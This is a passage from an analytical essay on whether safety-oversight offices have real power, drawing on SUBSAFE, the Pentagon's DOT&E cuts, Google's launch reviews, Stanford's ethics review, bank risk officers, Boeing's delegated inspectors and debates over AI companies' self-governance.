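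The shuttle then flew until 2011 without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence about whether the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two in three chance of completing the remaining 22 without a loss.

### SUBSAFE and the burden of proof

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, has a much longer record. The Navy created it after the submarine USS Thresher sank in a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method and found that 14 percent were substandard, but the tests were allowed only on condition that they did not delay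 the vessel. That rate suggests the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. One or more of them probably failed and flooded the engine room.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, which now divides power among three offices. Program managers run cost and schedule. A technical authority owns the safety requirements and approves any exceptions. A safety and quality office audits everyone's compliance. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager presents the case for certification to a senior official. Representatives of the other two offices attend, and either can stop the process until someone resolves their concern.

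The program also solves much of the information problem in Aghion and Tirole's model. Certification requires "objective quality evidence", the Navy's term for weld records, test results and other documents signed by the person who did the work. Without that evidence the Navy doesn't certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", in Sullivan's words. A reviewer who has never seen a weld can therefore refuse the submarine because the weld's record is missing. The program manager has to show that the submarine is safe, so reviewers don't have to prove that it is in danger, as NASA's engineers had to with Columbia.

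Auditors then check the evidence. Before a submarine goes to sea, they examine a sample of the work done on it, including some of the installed equipment. In separate audits, they examine the shipyards, engineering offices and headquarters to see whether their procedures can produce sound work. Shipyards and the fleet must also audit themselves.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years, up to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, but better submarines surely explain some of it, since the earlier period begins with the boats of the First World War.

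SUBSAFE still needed repair in the mid-1980s, when reviews found complacency "fostered by past success" and people had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy set up the separate safety and quality office in 1985, two decades after the program began, to strengthen the checks. The Columbia board called SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures", but Sullivan told Congress that mandatory staff cuts were continuing and that he worried about the Navy's ability to provide adequate technical support and oversight in the near future.

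### The Pentagon's test office

Staff cuts have since tested a reviewer whose authority comes from an act of Congress. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The office advised the council that reviewed requirements for new weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

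By law, a major weapons program can't begin operational testing until the director of DOT&E approves the test plan in writing, and can't move to full production until the director has reported on the results. The director can't forbid production, however bad the results are. Other officials make the final decision, but they at least have to read what DOT&E found.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function the law did not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

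Published figures for the size of the cut differ because some are based on actual staff and others on authorized civilian posts. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians, so the new limit of 45 matches the cut of roughly half mentioned earlier. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, a cut of about three-quarters.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) says the reorganization streamlined some processes but concludes that it reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programs than before, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. Ending the contracts also cut off the staff's access to test data for about two months.

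The list of programs under DOT&E oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to the lawmakers' letter. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two to almost six. GAO also found that the senior civilians who lost their posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. Their rank had given the office's objections influence that was not written into law.

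By the end of July 2026, the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covers the lawmakers' letter demanding that Hegseth explain the removal. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of each report, which anyone may circulate. In their letter, the lawmakers describe public release as Congress's long-standing intent, which is a weaker protection than an explicit duty to publish.

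### What a statute protects

Hegseth left the office's legal powers in place, and programs still need its approval for their test plans. In the model's terms, he lowered E but left formal authority unchanged. If E falls from 0.2 to 0.05 while e stays at 0.9, the office's share of decisions drops from 20 to 5 percent, and the program's rises from 72 to about 86 percent.

The statute did make it harder to make the cut quietly. The Senate asked for the GAO audit, and Congress then required the department to request enough money each year for the director to perform the office's duties. According to the Office of Senator Warren, by May 2026 the department had provided neither a justification for the cuts nor the analysis of their effects that Congress had ordered. A duty to request "sufficient" money is hard to enforce if the official who ordered the cuts decides what is sufficient. Congress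 could protect the office's capacity more directly by setting a minimum staff size in law.

The effect of a reviewer shortage depends on whether programs can proceed without review. Under SUBSAFE's rules, a shortage should delay submarines, because a submarine without approved evidence stays uncertified. At DOT&E, the list of programs under oversight shrank as the staff did. The lawmakers asked what part the staff cuts played in that. If the shortage was the reason, weakening the office freed programs from its oversight. The SUBSAFE rule gives leaders a reason to keep reviewers, since cutting them hurts the schedule, but it also produces the queues described in the previous section, which create pressure for waivers.

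### Whether strong gates invite evasion

Hegseth justified the cuts partly by saying that redundant functions in the office affected the department's ability to deploy systems quickly. This reflects a broader objection that strong reviewers slow useful work and, as the model in the first section showed, give programs a reason to bypass them.

The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" already lets programs field equipment faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Staff at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, told GAO that the military services could use it to avoid certain operational tests, though GAO presents this as a concern and not as an established practice. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen its oversight of middle-tier programs. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that DOT&E's oversight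 list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026. A service that wanted to avoid DOT&E would therefore have a good chance of doing so through the middle tier. But this gap supports letting the reviewer decide which programs it covers as much as it supports weakening the review.

SUBSAFE also shows a cruder form of evasion. For 32 years, Elaine Thomas, the metallurgy director at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel for submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she faked results for more than 240 batches, about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy, and the steel went into 30 submarines. HeraldNet reported that, according to the criminal complaint, Thomas said she may have changed results because she thought testing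 toughness at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit, as the Navy required, was "a stupid requirement". A metallurgist training to replace her brought the fraud to light in 2017.

A demand for evidence had given her a reason to forge it, and decades of audits missed the forgery. A weaker gate would have left the foundry's steel just as poor and given the Navy fewer records to compare when it finally investigated. The problem was that the Navy relied on tests from the steel's seller. About half the castings were affected, so an independent laboratory that retested ten at random would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding nothing wrong. An AI office that accepts a program's own safety tests has the same problem, and can reduce it by repeating a few of them itself.

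SUBSAFE limits how much it slows useful work by covering very little. Its scope is only keeping water out of a submarine and bringing the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other organizations handle fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy defines in a manual which parts SUBSAFE covers, so a shipyard knows before it starts work whether the strict rules apply. An AI office with a veto over anything it dislikes about a product would slow far more work, and would also face the loss of initiative that Aghion and Tirole describe.

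It is unclear how much DOT&E slowed weapons programs. Hegseth cited an internal review, but in an August 2026 letter lawmakers were still asking to see the analysis behind his order. Some of any delay may come from involving testers too late, when changes are expensive. In December 2025, GAO found that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely left out bringing testers in early. The department had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by the date of the lawmakers' letter.

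## The view that reviewers gain authority by being useful

A reviewer who first sees a system shortly before its release finds problems when they are hardest to fix. Some people would make the reviewer useful enough that programs come much earlier, while the design can still change. Doing this raises s, the value of the office's help in the first section's inequality. The office may even give up its veto, because the prospect of a refusal keeps programs away.

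### What early access is worth

Suppose a product team plans to train a model on customers' messages. In the first week, a reviewer suggests removing the names, which takes a few days. If she suggests this six months later, the team has to train the model again. She could insist if she had a veto, but she would have to defend the delay to executives who have already announced a launch date. As an early adviser, she only has to convince an engineer who hasn't written the code yet.

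Reviewers' help also affects what programs tell them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has less reason to hide what he knows from a superior known for getting projects to work.

The same model implies a limit to an adviser's influence. In the previous section's example, an office without final authority decided only 2 percent of cases. The share could be much larger for questions outside the program's expertise, such as how criminals might misuse a product. But if the program understands a risk and wants to accept it, the adviser can only try to persuade the program otherwise.

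Some evidence from academic publishing suggests that late review changes little. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, can flag a finished paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compared 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn with their later public versions. In 217 cases, the authors had done nothing visible about the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they described the work. Only 76 papers, or 17 percent, had changed their methods or procedures, such as by adding a safety evaluation or tightening access to data.

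Nishi and colleagues attribute part of this to timing, since most authors have collected their data and run their experiments before any reviewer sees the paper. They therefore recommend an earlier ethics review. But they also found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. That suggests the reviewers' power over the decision mattered too, which is a problem for the view that helpfulness can replace power. The 17 percent may understate the effect of the flags, because authors who abandoned a project over an ethical concern never produced a second version to compare.

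### Toolmakers and insiders

In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) studied risk managers at two British banks over five years. They looked at how the managers built personal ties with decision makers and how the managers adopted, used and reworked tools, which the study calls toolmaking. Risk managers became influential by making tools that others in the bank adopted. This might work because an executive who plans her business with a risk manager's tool has accepted his judgment about which risks to count, although nobody ordered her to.

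A long field study of two banks can follow this process closely, but it can't show how often the process succeeds. Reviewers can also gain influence without improving safety. If a popular tool leaves out an important risk, the mistake spreads as more people use the tool.

Research on corporate privacy officers supports a similar approach. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders in the field, at nine companies according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. In a later interview with the privacy scholar Solove, the two researchers described "distributed expertise", in which companies place privacy staff inside business units to take part in product development from the start. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *The Modern Privacy Function*, argue that this daily work requires "trusted insider status,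 not independence". They want business units to see privacy staff as partners, and doubt that a law requiring companies to appoint a chief privacy officer would achieve this on its own.

The choice of interviewees limits what these findings can show. Officers with good reputations described what they believed worked, and the researchers did not compare them with officers who had embedded staff and failed. Embedding may have made these officers effective, or executives who already cared about privacy may have both hired strong officers and let them place staff in the business units.

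### Google's launch engineers

Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* says engineers are likely to sidestep a process that they find too burdensome or of too little value, especially close to a deadline. The company sometimes had 70 launches a week, counting any new code that changed what users saw. At first, some experienced engineers volunteered to advise on launches. In 2004, Google created a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers, who advised developers and kept the various teams moving. They also signed off on launches they judged safe.

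The Google team's checklist shows how a review can save a program work. Next to a question about whether users could abuse the service, it listed the shared system for limiting the number of requests. Developers who used that system didn't have to build the protection themselves. As more products used the same systems, the team could replace long parts of the checklist with a single line.

The launch engineers tried to keep the list short. Anyone who wanted to add a question had to show why it mattered, ideally by pointing to a past launch that had gone badly, and for a time also needed a vice president's approval. The team also had an early form of risk tiers. A launch with no new server software and less than a 10 percent increase in traffic got an almost trivial checklist, and by 2008 such launches made up 30 percent of reviews.

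The team averaged five engineers and handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years, or over 80 per engineer per year. Even so, Google admits that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service there "had become a legend". *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) describes how the company later automated the checklist as a self-service tool, which other teams reused.

This is Google's own account, and it includes no figures on how many launches skipped the review or how many failures the review prevented. It also concerns a risk that product teams badly wanted to avoid, since a crash on a service's first day hurts its developers as well as its users. The developers and the launch engineers therefore wanted nearly the same thing. A team has less reason to want help with a harm that falls on strangers, such as fraud committed with its model. An AI oversight office that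 copied Google's method might get many questions about reliability and few about misuse.

### Advice with grant money attached

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which deals with harms to outsiders, combines advice with a requirement. Researchers who apply for certain grants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. After the funding program chooses proposals on merit, a panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy comments on these statements. The program releases the money only when the review is complete.

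Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 AI research proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

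In a survey of the small projects, 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced their design. That figure is uncertain, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives it a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 projects answered, and if the review had influenced none of the other 12, the share would fall to roughly 38 percent. The survey had no comparison group, and a few participants said they had applied partly because the program included an ethics review.

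Interviews with 16 of the researchers turned up fewer definite changes. Four named a specific change they had made, and two of them called it significant. One engineering team was thinking of reorganizing its whole project around privacy. Another six said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Four in 16, or 25 percent, is much closer to the 17 percent that Nishi and colleagues found by comparing papers, though the two groups are too different for a firm comparison.

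The panel also accepted changes of varying strength. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and the panel asked which design features would stop employers or governments from misusing them. The researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what should happen once the technology left the laboratory. They then promised to explain the privacy features in every paper from the project. The panel judged this commitment and its conversations with the team appropriate to the level of risk. The promise might influence other researchers, but it would not restrain an employer who bought the sensors.

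The panel's influence seems to have come partly from the condition on funding. Among researchers whom the panel hadn't asked for a response, 37 percent said they would take part again only if the funder required it, so an entirely voluntary service would have lost them. The review also helped before anyone had offered advice. One interviewee said the team spent two hours thinking up harmful uses of its technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Timing mattered too, since one researcher said the panel's points might have changed the project if data collection had not already finished.

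Bernstein and colleagues report that panelists found it hard to act as coaches and were naturally inclined to behave like academic reviewers. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers by November 2024, and its organizers described coaching as a central part of their method.

They also describe a return visit of the kind the service-provider model predicts. A team was building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, which someone could misuse to design poisons. The panel encouraged stronger safeguards. After consulting federal officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily came back for more help. The review then began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is a single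 case that the review's own staff chose to report, but the researchers did disclose a serious problem to people who could have recommended against their funding.

### Capture and the banks' risk officers

An office that programs can choose not to use may start to give them the advice they want. This drift toward the interests of those it reviews is called capture, and it does not require bribery or bad faith. If programs keep using a testing tool that helps them release sooner and avoid one that finds embarrassing faults, a manager who judges tools by their number of users will put money into the first. NASA's safety staff depended on program budgets, but an office that provides services can depend just as heavily on programs' goodwill, and that dependence is harder to spot in the accounts.

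American banks may have experienced something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the use of derivatives at the 157 largest banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. According to a University of Toronto summary of the research, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps, but no more likely to use safer, traditional kinds such as futures.

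In Pernell's explanation, risk managers gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost it when the economy boomed in the 1990s. To win it back, they stressed their ability to increase profits for a given level of risk rather than to prevent losses. When new laws in the early 2000s encouraged banks to promote risk managers to senior posts, those managers already regarded derivatives as good tools for the job. Their presence may also have led other executives to take less care, because they assumed somebody else was now handling risk.

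The pattern fits capture, but it could have other explanations. A bank planning to expand in complex derivatives has good reason to appoint a risk officer first. Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management* that good risk management lets a company take on riskier projects, so a rise in risk is not always a sign of failure.

A natural experiment can separate the effect of the appointment from the reasons for it. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that already complied. It also compared banks just above each threshold with those just below it. The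 study covered 94 banks and measured risk from swings in their share prices.

Neither the committees nor the officers had a significant effect on bank risk. One of the two methods gave weak evidence that the officers raised risk, and the other gave none. Bank risk fell after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly credited the new officers with the drop. This result undercuts both the claim that appointing a risk officer makes a bank reckless and the claim that it makes a bank safe. The comparison around the thresholds leaves out the very largest banks, where officers might matter more.

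Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the standing of risk managers at 74 large banks and reached a more favorable conclusion. Their index included whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored high in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis. Over nine years, a one standard deviation increase in the index was associated with a 0.62 standard deviation decrease in tail risk, the average loss on the market's worst days.

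Cautious banks may prefer both strong risk managers and safe investments. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by following changes within each bank and accounting for its past risk, though these methods give weaker evidence than a change imposed by law. The bank studies suggest that a title alone does little. High standing may help if the officer's job is to prevent disasters, but it may do harm if the officer rose by promising higher returns. An oversight office that reports its success as the number of launches it has helped along encourages its staff to advance by promising gains rather than by preventing disasters.

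### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

Embedding a reviewer in a program gives her early access, but she also has to be willing to pass on bad news. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do part of that work. Some Boeing employees had this role when the company developed the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

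In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The report, written by the committee's majority staff, found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell the agency important information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to a passage reproduced by AirInsight. In 2016, a Boeing employee in this role raised concerns inside the company but not with the FAA, and the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes, Business Jet Traveler reported.

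These employees had the insider status and early access that Bamberger and Mulligan recommend for privacy staff. They knew about problems two years before the first crash, but that knowledge gave them too little influence over the design, and it never reached the agency that could have refused to certify the aircraft.

The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on members of the unit that did the delegated work (Claims Journal, 2020). Such letters open an inquiry and don't establish that pressure occurred. A later Senate Commerce Committee document describes undue pressure as a "continued problem" that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was still investigating. It also describes an employee who had to prepare General Electric engines to pass certain tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA. He said the arrangement "would cross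 a line that should not be crossed".

Boeing's case is a better test of embedding reviewers than of helpfulness, since the employees were not trying to attract programs to a voluntary service. It also can't show how often insiders stay silent, because investigators studied the arrangement only after two crashes. Independence from Boeing did not solve the problem by itself. Managers at the FAA, the regulator, overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

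### Dividing help from refusal

Supporters of the service-provider model can reply that the person who helps a program doesn't have to be the person who can stop it. One group of staff would work inside programs and give advice, while another, with separate managers and a separate budget, would decide whether a system may go ahead. An organization could also divide the work by stage, with advice during design and a decision before release.

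Mulligan and Bamberger worry that high-stakes fights over a company's values could derail the daily work of building privacy into products, so they would leave that daily work to separate staff whom the business units trust. Stanford's review divides the work by stage and partly by person. Panelists write their first comments anonymously. The chairs then deal with the researchers, partly to protect relations between colleagues. At the end, the panel makes a recommendation, and the funding program makes the final decision.

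This is evidence that organizations can run such arrangements, but not that they work better than the alternative, because none of these studies compared a divided office with a combined one. Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals in its first year, so that year gives little evidence of how researchers would treat their advisers after a refusal. Google's launch engineers both helped developers and signed off on launches, and the company does not report that this drove developers away. A combined role may be fine where the reviewer and the program's staff are worried about the same failure.

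Dividing the roles creates a new difficulty over information. The reviewer who can refuse needs to know what the adviser knows, but a program will confide less in an adviser who reports everything. An invented example shows what is at stake. Let h be the value to the program of help with a problem, and L its loss if the reviewer learns of the problem. The adviser passes the problem on with probability r, and the reviewer's own tests would find it anyway with probability d. Telling the adviser makes a difference to the reviewer only if the adviser reports the problem and the tests would have missed it, so the program tells the adviser when

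h > r(1 − d)L

With h = 60, this gives the following results.

| Loss if the reviewer learns (L) | Adviser reports (r) | Tests find it (d) | Expected cost of telling | Program tells the adviser | Reviewer learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 20% | 80 | No | 20% of the time |
| 100 | 50% | 20% | 40 | Yes | 60% of the time |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 50 | Yes | 100% of the time |
| 300 | 50% | 20% | 120 | No | 20% of the time |

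For a moderate problem, some confidentiality raises the reviewer's chance of hearing about it from 20 to 60 percent. In the last row, where the problem is serious enough to threaten the release, the program hides it even from a fairly discreet adviser. The program would confide in an adviser who always reported such problems only if the tests had more than an 80 percent chance of finding them anyway. Punishing concealment would lower that threshold, but someone has to discover the concealment first. Friendly advisers can therefore learn of many moderate problems, but finding the most serious ones still requires tests that the program doesn't control.

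## The view that the office exists for appearance

Only an organization's leaders can give reviewers tests that programs don't control, and some critics doubt that leaders want to. In this view, leaders set up an oversight office to satisfy regulators, customers, investors or the press, and never meant it to stop anything. They deliberately keep q, the chance of punishment in the first section's inequality, close to zero, so a bypass isn't a fault in the office's design.

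An office that exists for appearance may still receive every case. A visible bypass would embarrass leaders who care about appearances, so they have good reason to make review quick and painless. Suppose the office's help is worth 50, a month's delay means a loss of 200, review takes a tenth of a month, and reviewers ask for so little that k is only 10. The total burden of submitting is then 30, less than the value of the help, so programs submit even if q is zero. The office can report complete coverage without having changed any system. A high submission rate is therefore not evidence against this view, and what happens when the office objects matters more.

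### Why organizations adopt structures they don't use

The theory behind this view comes from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations keep adding departments and procedures when research often finds that people ignore them in their daily work. They answered that many of these structures come from outside expectations: people assume that a proper organization has a personnel department or a safety program, whether or not anyone has checked that it works. Having one makes an organization look responsible, which helps it attract money and fend off accusations of negligence.

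Safety departments are among their examples. They write that a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid looking negligent, whether or not anyone enforces them. Economic forecasts can reassure investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". After a failure, managers can also point to the forecasts to show that they had acted prudently.

These structures can get in the way of the work, so organizations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers let professionals work without close supervision, state goals vaguely, avoid collecting data on results and make inspections ceremonial. A strict inspection would only document the gap between policy and practice. Boards and government agencies often cooperate because they find it easier to accept an organization's credentials than to inspect its work.

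Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate learned too little. AI safety is also hard to judge, since a release that causes no visible harm may have been safe or merely lucky.

The article is theoretical and doesn't test its claims. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence that holds a decoupled organization together as "in no way fraudulent", and they think openly admitting the gap between structure and practice would destroy the legitimacy the structure brings. Leaders may sincerely believe in a safety department because nobody has looked at what it does. Evidence that an office is decoupled therefore doesn't by itself show that leaders planned it that way.

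### Symbolic compliance with vague laws

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organizations, explained in a 1992 article on American civil rights law how a law can encourage offices that exist for appearance (summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, 2024). She argued that organizations largely decide for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates their procedures and is weakly enforced. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers responded by creating new offices and positions, and others copied the responses that survived legal challenges.

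In 1999, Edelman and two co-authors examined this process in the courts. Many employers had set up internal grievance procedures to protect themselves from liability, whether or not the procedures reduced discrimination. Judges could then come to treat such a procedure as evidence that an employer had made a reasonable effort, and in those cases employers had helped shape the standard by which courts judged them. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman also blames the lack of clear measures of results, without which it is hard to show that an office is achieving nothing.

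California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. According to Just Security (2026), both require developers to disclose what their models can do, but neither requires substantive safeguards or lets regulators halt a deployment. A developer therefore has a stronger legal reason to employ people who write disclosures than to give those people power over a release.

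Enforcement seems to influence where companies build compliance programs. *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) finds that these programs exist almost everywhere in areas where enforcement has been significant, such as bribery, money laundering and antitrust, and that many of them expressly tolerate some misconduct. This fits the claim that leaders build such programs for outsiders. But an office built for outsiders may still be useful, since a program that exists because executives fear prosecutors may still catch people paying bribes.

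### What a survey of ethics programs found

In late 1994, Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran sent questionnaires to the people responsible for ethics at 990 of America's largest industrial and service companies. Of the 254 companies that replied, 98 percent had a written ethics policy, but many devoted little staff or time to it. Only 30 percent had an ethics office, and just over half of those offices had at most one full-time employee besides clerical staff. When a single officer was responsible for ethics, that person usually spent at most a tenth of their working time on it. About half of the companies never asked outsiders to help evaluate the program.

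Newswise's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, a press release about the study, said that most companies with ethics programs were only "going through the motions". That claim goes further than the study's figures, which measure resources and activities. A company with a small ethics office might rely on its ordinary managers to enforce the policy. The figures could also understate the problem, because only about a quarter of companies replied, and those with the least to show may have been the least willing to answer.

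The same three researchers looked at motives more directly in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999). They distinguished ethics programs integrated into a company's work from those the company could easily decouple from it. A code of conduct that employees sign and forget would be easy to decouple. It would be harder if managers had to follow the code to be promoted. The researchers expected from theory that outside pressure would encourage the easily decoupled kind and that commitment from top managers could encourage both, and their survey and archival data generally supported this.

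A companion study, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), found that outside factors had more influence on the scope of an ethics program, while managers' commitment had more influence on how it tried to control behavior. If AI oversight follows the same pattern, a published policy or a safety board is weak evidence of what leaders want, because leaders would create one whether or not they were sincere. A review that can affect a manager's bonus or a launch date is better evidence of commitment. But these findings are correlations from ethics programs of the 1990s, and they can't establish why any particular company acted as it did.

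A program kept for show may also do harm. *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk* (MacLean, Litzky and Holderness) studied 182 professionals in the drug and financial industries. Where companies had adopted ethics programs without putting them into practice, employees were more cynical about the organization and unethical behavior was more common. The misconduct could have caused some of the cynicism. *The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) describes similar dangers at a large financial firm where deceptive sales were widespread and the compliance program was disconnected from the business. Employees who see that one set of rules is only for show may reasonably suspect the same of others.

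### The case against self-governance in AI

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI directors who voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, have made the best-known case that AI companies can't oversee themselves. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024) argues that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on the board that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

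Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, made a related complaint when he resigned in May 2024, saying the company had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products". Later that month, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions. Altman was one of its first members, Fortune (2024) reported, so the executive most responsible for launches was helping to oversee their safety.

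Toner and McCauley's argument, however, doesn't depend on leaders having created an oversight office for show. They write that "even with the best of intentions", self-regulation without outside oversight will end up unenforceable, in a passage quoted in DiBenedetto's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency*. A board could be set up in earnest and still fail once enough money was at stake. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two directors who joined after the dispute, rejected their account, citing a law firm's review which found that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman.

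Toner and McCauley propose government regulation as the remedy. They also warn that badly designed laws could burden smaller companies, protect established ones from competition or leave regulators under the industry's influence, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024). ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) gives another reason to look outside the company, which is that even a board fully insulated from investors would need someone with the power and the motive to keep it to its mission.

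Research on pollution offers some support for outside enforcement. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when symbolic promises to self-regulate lead to better compliance, using American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Organizations with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations. Some organizations did keep their promises, which counts against dismissing every voluntary commitment as empty.

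The form of enforcement may also matter. Kalev and Dobbin, in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, found that government reviews of employers' compliance seemed better than lawsuits at producing lasting change, though the reviews' effect depended on the regulatory environment. Similar reviews of frontier AI developers would need experts whom the developers don't employ. According to a 2026 Fortune commentary, most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, but outside groups already have much of what independent evaluation requires. In this account, independent evaluation still needs a system that requires and rewards it.

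### Three replies

An office that leaders created for show may not stay that way. An organization that wants to look serious will tend to staff it with people who have good reputations and may not be willing to lose them. These people can quote the company's public promises to its executives, and their colleagues elsewhere will notice if the company breaks those promises. Meyer and Rowan themselves observe that people who help maintain a ceremonial structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes.

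Compliance staff also gain standing from the threat of punishment. Edelman noticed that lawyers and consultants who explain the law to companies often exaggerate its dangers, which increases their influence and the demand for their services. An AI oversight office could gain real authority in the same way, even if its formal powers stayed the same. But it might then concentrate on harms that could lead to lawsuits and neglect the others.

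Another reply is that leaders mean what they say about safety but feel unable to act on it alone. According to *Artificially incautious*, senior figures at the big AI companies privately share some of the fears of researchers who think AI could cause human extinction, yet the companies continue. Suppose two developers score each outcome by profit and safety combined. Each gets 10 if both hold their models for full review and 6 if neither does. If only one skips review, it gets 12 and the other gets 4. Each then does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither skipped.

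A leader in this position should welcome a rule that binds both companies, while one who wants only the appearance of oversight should resist any rule that would give reviewers real power. Lobbying is therefore useful evidence of a leader's motives, but it can mislead. An established company might support strict rules because they would hurt smaller rivals, as Toner and McCauley's warning about competition implies.

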